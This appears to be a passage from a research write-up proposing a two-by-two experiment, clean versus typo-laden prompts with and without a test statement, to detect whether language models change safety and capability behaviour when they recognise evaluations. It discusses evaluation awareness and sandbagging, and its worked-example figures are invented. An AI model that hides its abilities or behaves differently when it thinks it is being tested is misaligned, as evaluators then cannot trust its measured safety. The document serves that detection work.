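As of October 2026, no published study appears to combine noisy prompts, a measure of test recognition, and both safety and control tasks, though two studies come close.

David and colleagues gave three open models 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, each in a clean version, one with a mixture of typing errors, and one with errors in every second word. Another model judged whether the replies to the clean and noisy versions reflected the same understanding of the request and the same decision to refuse or comply. On harmful prompts, the decision changed in 27 of 294 pairs (about 9%), 12 times towards refusal and 15 times towards compliance, so refusals fell by a net 1 percentage point. A consistent average shift of more than about 5 points is unlikely for these models and prompts, but the experiment did not measure whether the models took the prompts for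 tests.

In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) varied the language of a request and what the model was told about testing. They gave four open models 199 harmful and 200 harmless requests in English and five Indian languages. In one condition, a note before the request described the conversation as a formal safety evaluation in which reviewers recorded unsafe responses as failures. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that two of the models refused.

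| Model and language | No note | Note about the test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, English | 80.9 | 91.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, average of five Indian languages | 68.4 | 88.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B, English | 71.9 | 87.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B, average of five Indian languages | 83.1 | 92.5 |

The note shrank the effect of translation on refusal rates in both models. Without it, translation lowered Qwen's rate by about 12 points and raised Gemma's by 11. With it, the differences were only 3 and about 5 points. One explanation for both is that the note pushed every rate towards 90%, leaving less room for languages to differ. This is simpler than lost recognition, which would predict Qwen's results if the translated requests looked less like tests until the note corrected this, but would not predict the rise in Gemma's refusals.

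A rough calculation supports this. In English, the note cut Qwen's rate of failing to refuse by 55%, from 19.1% to 8.5%. If it had cut the rate by the same share in the Indian languages, the gap would have shrunk by about 7 points, which is most of the 9-point reduction observed. Garg and colleagues did not measure recognition, so the cause of the rest is unclear.

### A combined design

The design below is a proposal that nobody has yet run. At its centre is a two-by-two comparison, with the same questions in all four cells:

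| | No statement | Statement that the prompt is a test |
|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | A | B |
| Noisy prompt | C | D |

The statement has no typos and is identical in B and D. If noise changes behaviour by lowering test recognition, the statement should restore recognition and undo the change. The measure is the interaction, which is the effect of noise without the statement minus its effect with the statement:

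interaction = (C − A) − (D − B)

Comparing A with B measures the effect of the statement itself. If a model already recognises the clean prompt as a test, the statement adds no information, so the model's behaviour should hardly change. In Garg and colleagues' experiment, the note raised refusal of harmful English requests by 10.6 points on average. Either the models had not fully recognised the test, or the note affected them in another way. The second explanation is quite plausible, because the note warned that unsafe responses count as failures, which is close to an instruction to refuse.

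A plain statement such as "This prompt is part of a test" would be safer, but it doesn't give the test's purpose, which can matter. In a before-and-after comparison by Zhuang and Aranguri, a statement about a safety test raised refusal by 3.9 points, while one about a test of ability raised it by 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant. Researchers should also try a second wording that names the purpose the model infers from the clean prompt.

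The design also needs a placebo, a note of similar length that does not mention testing, because almost any official-sounding notice may make a model more careful. Garg and colleagues found that a note about logging responses for product improvement raised refusals of harmful requests by 2.5 points. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, saying that a situation was real lowered harmful compliance about as much as saying that a grader would assess the answer. A statement about real use is therefore a poor placebo. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found the same problem in a pilot with 20 requests. One model's refusal rate was 11.8 points higher when the prompt described a test than when it was neutral, but only 4.3 points higher than when it described real use.

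#### Noise and control tasks

Researchers could test prompts with typos in 2, 5, 10 and 20% of words. Using several rates is useful because a model's recognition of the test and its comprehension of the prompt may fall at different rates, and a change in behaviour caused by lost recognition should track recognition. Scores may not fall steadily as typos increase. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) put typos in every fourth, third or second word of legal questions, and not every model did worse at each step.

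A standard tool would make results easier to compare. *perturber* (2026) describes a program with 68 named text changes and a test of how well each one preserves meaning. The test exposed two defects in the program, so it is better to check that a change is harmless than to assume it.

The noise should affect only the question. Jain and colleagues, for example, kept typos out of system prompts and answer-format markers. Their method of splitting correctly spelt words into unusual tokens could serve as another control, because it disrupts the model's input without making the writer look careless. If it shifts behaviour as much as typos do, the disrupted tokens are a more likely cause than the writer's apparent carelessness.

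Each dangerous-capability test needs a control matched for reading difficulty, answer format, length and baseline score. The harmful requests need to be compared with a similar number of harmless requests that resemble them. Zhou and colleagues had too few harmless requests, and their estimates for these ranged from −8 to +6 points.

#### Measuring and grading

Researchers should measure recognition in all four cells, using both a separate conversation and a probe. Probe results can depend on how the prompts describe real use, even when the prompts have the same layout. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) paired one description of a test with several descriptions of real use and built a direction from each pair. The paper's summary statistic rose steadily with model size under one real-use description but was highest in the smallest model under another. Researchers should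 therefore choose several descriptions in advance and report the results for all of them.

A model's mentions of testing could be a third measure if the rule for counting them is strict. The rubric reproduced in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) excludes remarks about the answer format unless the model connects them to being tested. Noisy prompts need a strict rule because a comment on spelling can be mistaken for suspicion of a test. One model in the legal study began several answers with "Likely a typo", although the prompt asked for only the answer.

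In another conversation, experimenters should ask the model what each prompt requests. Graders then sort the replies to harmful and harmless requests into Maddula's four categories, with "useful help" replacing the "harmful compliance" category for harmless requests.

A second grader should score every saved reply, and people should check a sample from each cell, because average agreement can hide errors concentrated in one condition. Native speakers agreed with Garg and colleagues' automatic labels on 93 to 96% of replies in four of the Indian languages, but on only 79% in Telugu. In every Telugu disagreement, the grader had labelled the reply a refusal and the speaker had labelled it compliance. The same kind of error at one noise level would make it look as though the noise had made the model safer.

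Reply limits can cause similar problems. Zhou and colleagues found that a limit of 1,024 tokens cut short 10% of one model's replies, and that this share varied by 6.8 percentage points between versions of the prompts. Raising the limit to 4,096 tokens reduced the share to 0.8%.

### A worked example

Suppose a researcher runs the experiment at one noise level and collects 500 independent answers in each cell. The numbers here are invented. The questions need written answers, so guesses are almost never correct.

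| Percentage correct | Clean | Noisy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, no statement | 90 | 84 | −6 |
| Dangerous-capability questions, no statement | 50 | 58 | +8 |
| Dangerous-capability questions, with statement | 50 | 46 | −4 |

Without the statement, the difference in differences is 8 − (−6) = 14 points. If the answers are independent, its standard error is the square root of the sum of p(1 − p)/n over the four cells, where p is the proportion correct and n is 500. The standard error is therefore 3.8 points, and the 95% confidence interval is about 7 to 21 points. Noise clearly affected the two tasks differently, but the interval doesn't show why.

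With the statement, noise lowers the dangerous-capability score by 4 points instead of raising it by 8. The interaction is 8 − (−4) = 12 points, with an interval of about 3 to 21. If the statement restored recognition and had no other effect, then without it noise lowered the score by 4 points through comprehension loss and raised it by 12 by revealing hidden ability, for a net rise of 8.

The maths questions need the statement too, because it might simply make a model read noisy text more carefully. If the maths score again falls from 90% to 84%, the maths interaction is zero and the difference between the two interactions is still 12 points. The interval widens to about 1 to 23 points because the estimate now depends on eight scores.

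#### Does the fall in recognition fit?

The researcher can also check whether recognition fell far enough to explain the change. Suppose the model identifies 98% of clean questions and 68% of noisy ones as coming from a test. For this 30-point fall to raise its score by 12 points, the model would need to score 40 points higher on questions it doesn't recognise as test material than on those it does. That is possible for a model that scores 50% while sandbagging and could score about 90%. If recognition had fallen by only 5 points, the required difference would be 240 points, so lost recognition could not explain the gain.

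#### Harmful requests

Suppose the same model also answers 500 harmful requests in each version, without the statement.

| Percentage of responses | Clean | Noisy |
|---|---|---|
| Safe response | 92 | 80 |
| Harmful compliance | 8 | 14 |
| Comprehension failure | 0 | 6 |

Safe responses, here mostly refusals, fall by 12 points. Half of that fall is an increase in harmful help, and the other half is an increase in misunderstandings. A researcher who counted only refusals would report twice the real increase in harmful help.

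The 6-point rise in harmful compliance has an interval of about 2 to 10. If harmful compliance with the statement were 8% in both versions, the interaction would also be 6 points, but its interval would be about 1 to 11. Even a complete reversal would therefore be only just distinguishable from no interaction.

#### Sample size

If the true interaction on the dangerous-capability questions were 12 points, an experiment of this size would detect it about 77% of the time. Detecting a true interaction of 6 points 80% of the time would require about 2,200 answers per cell.

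These figures assume independent answers. Asking 100 questions five times each also yields 500 answers, but answers to the same question tend to agree. If their correlation were 0.5, the 500 answers would estimate a cell's score only as precisely as 167 independent answers. Using each question in all four cells recovers some precision, because differences in difficulty between questions partly cancel when the cells are compared.

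### What each explanation predicts

The table gives the interaction that each explanation predicts when noise has shifted behaviour.

| Explanation | Effect of the statement on the shift | Predicted interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Noise lowered test recognition | Undoes it | As large as the part of the shift due to recognition |
| Noise raised test recognition | Undoes it, because both versions now seem like tests | Same, but the original shift is usually in the opposite direction |
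| Comprehension loss | None | None |
| Grading artefact | None, unless the statement changes the answer format | None |
| Refusal that depends on particular words | None, unless the statement makes the model more cautious in general | None |
| Inference about the writer | May undo it, by identifying the writer as a tester | Possibly as large as for lost recognition |

The Haiku result shows how the comparison could help. A statement about testing would not change which block of code the grader read, so if it left the model's layout alone, the false gain would appear in both columns. The same would be true if typos helped by splitting the prompt into more tokens, giving the model more processing before it answered, as a reader of *Adding Typos Made Haiku's Accuracy Go Up* suggested, because a statement would not remove the extra tokens.

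Refusal that depends on wording is harder to exclude, because a statement that changes baseline compliance can also change the size of noise's effect in percentage points. Suppose noise raises harmful compliance from 10% to 20% without the statement and from 5% to 10% with it. The interaction is 5 points, but noise doubled the rate both times. The statement may have made the model more cautious in general without changing how much its refusals depend on wording. Researchers should therefore report odds ratios as well as percentage points. In this example, noise multiplies the odds of harmful compliance by 2.25 without the statement and 2.11 with it, so there is little sign of an interaction on that scale. The A–B comparison would also reveal the problem, since the statement halved compliance with clean prompts.

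The two-by-two comparison is worst at ruling out the rival explanation that the model is responding to what it infers about the writer. If typos make a model infer that a careless teenager wrote the request, stating that the prompt is a test could make it infer that a researcher wrote it instead. The shift could then disappear even if the model had never considered whether it was in a test.

As with patients' messages, giving both versions the same description of the writer could help separate these explanations. If the shift remains with that description but disappears when the statement about testing is added, reduced test recognition becomes a more likely explanation.

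### Models that ignore or doubt the statement

A model that ignores the statement will show no interaction, whatever caused the shift, and this may be common. According to *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace*, an explicit notice about evaluation shifted refusals in two of six models and left four roughly unchanged. This is weak evidence, because the forum LessWrong rejected the post under its rule against text written with a language model. The unchanged results also have at least three possible causes: the models may have overlooked the notice, already recognised the test without it, or recognised the test without changing their behaviour.

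Measuring recognition in cell D would distinguish some of these cases. In the worked example, noise lowers recognition from 98% to 68%. If the statement raised recognition only to 75%, it would reverse less than a quarter of that drop, and the expected interaction would fall from 12 points to about 3. An effect that small would usually go undetected with 500 answers per cell.

A model may also treat the statement as an attempt to manipulate it and refuse more often, because people who want harmful help sometimes claim that they are only running a test. This might happen more in cell D, where a formal announcement of a test looks odd beside a badly typed message. Putting the statement in the system prompt makes it less likely to look like the user's own claim, but researchers may not have that option for some models. Gemma has no separate system role, so Garg and colleagues put their notes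 in the user's message for every model.

The whole procedure could be checked on a model trained to add type hints only when it recognises a test, as in *Measuring non-verbalised eval awareness*. If typos reduce both recognition and type hints, and the statement restores both, the procedure can detect the effect it was designed to find. If recognition falls but the hints remain, either the trained habit or the recognition measure is unreliable.

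The choice of model matters because training can make a model less likely to believe some statements. Tim Hua and colleagues' model was trained to resist claims that it was in real use, though *Some short prompts can still trick an eval-aware model organism* found that this training was only partly effective. The two-by-two comparison needs a model that believes it is being tested when told that it is. Researchers should therefore check this before adding any typos.

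### Many comparisons

The full design has 60 comparisons, from four noise levels, three tasks and five models. If noise had no effect, about three comparisons would still be significant at the 5% level by chance. If the tests were also independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 95%.

The simplest protection against selection bias is to choose one main comparison in advance, such as the interaction on dangerous-capability questions in one model at one noise level. A pilot on separate questions can identify the noise level that lowers test recognition most while leaving comprehension nearly intact. Choosing the level with the largest behaviour change and then reporting that change from the same data would repeat the bias in the weight-noise experiments.

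Researchers need to correct the remaining comparisons for multiple testing. Holm's method limits the chance of even one false positive. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less than that number, and so on. If a corrected value is lower than the one before it, the method raises it to match. The 12-point interaction in the example has a p-value of about 0.007. If that were the smallest in its group, it would remain significant among seven tests but not among eight.

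The Benjamini–Hochberg method, which Tice and colleagues used, is less strict than Holm's because it limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. The choice of method can change the conclusion. For example, two of Zhou and colleagues' comparisons had uncorrected p-values of 0.013. Correcting for all 46 tests in that analysis raised these above 0.4 with Holm's method, but to 0.037 with Benjamini–Hochberg. Holm's method suits a claim about one particular model, and Benjamini–Hochberg is reasonable for choosing which models to study next.

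A nonsignificant interaction does not show that the interaction is zero. Researchers can use an equivalence test to show that it is close to zero. The test checks whether the data exclude any effect larger than a limit chosen beforehand. *DeflectBench* (2026), a study of whether models will write misleading arguments, used one to conclude that refusal rates at four levels of controversy were within 5 points of each other.

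Applying the same 5-point limit to an interaction would require a large sample. If scores were near 50% and the true interaction were zero, a study would need about 3,400 independent answers per cell to have an 80% chance of establishing equivalence. With 500 per cell, even an estimate of exactly zero would not rule out interactions of up to about 7 points in either direction.
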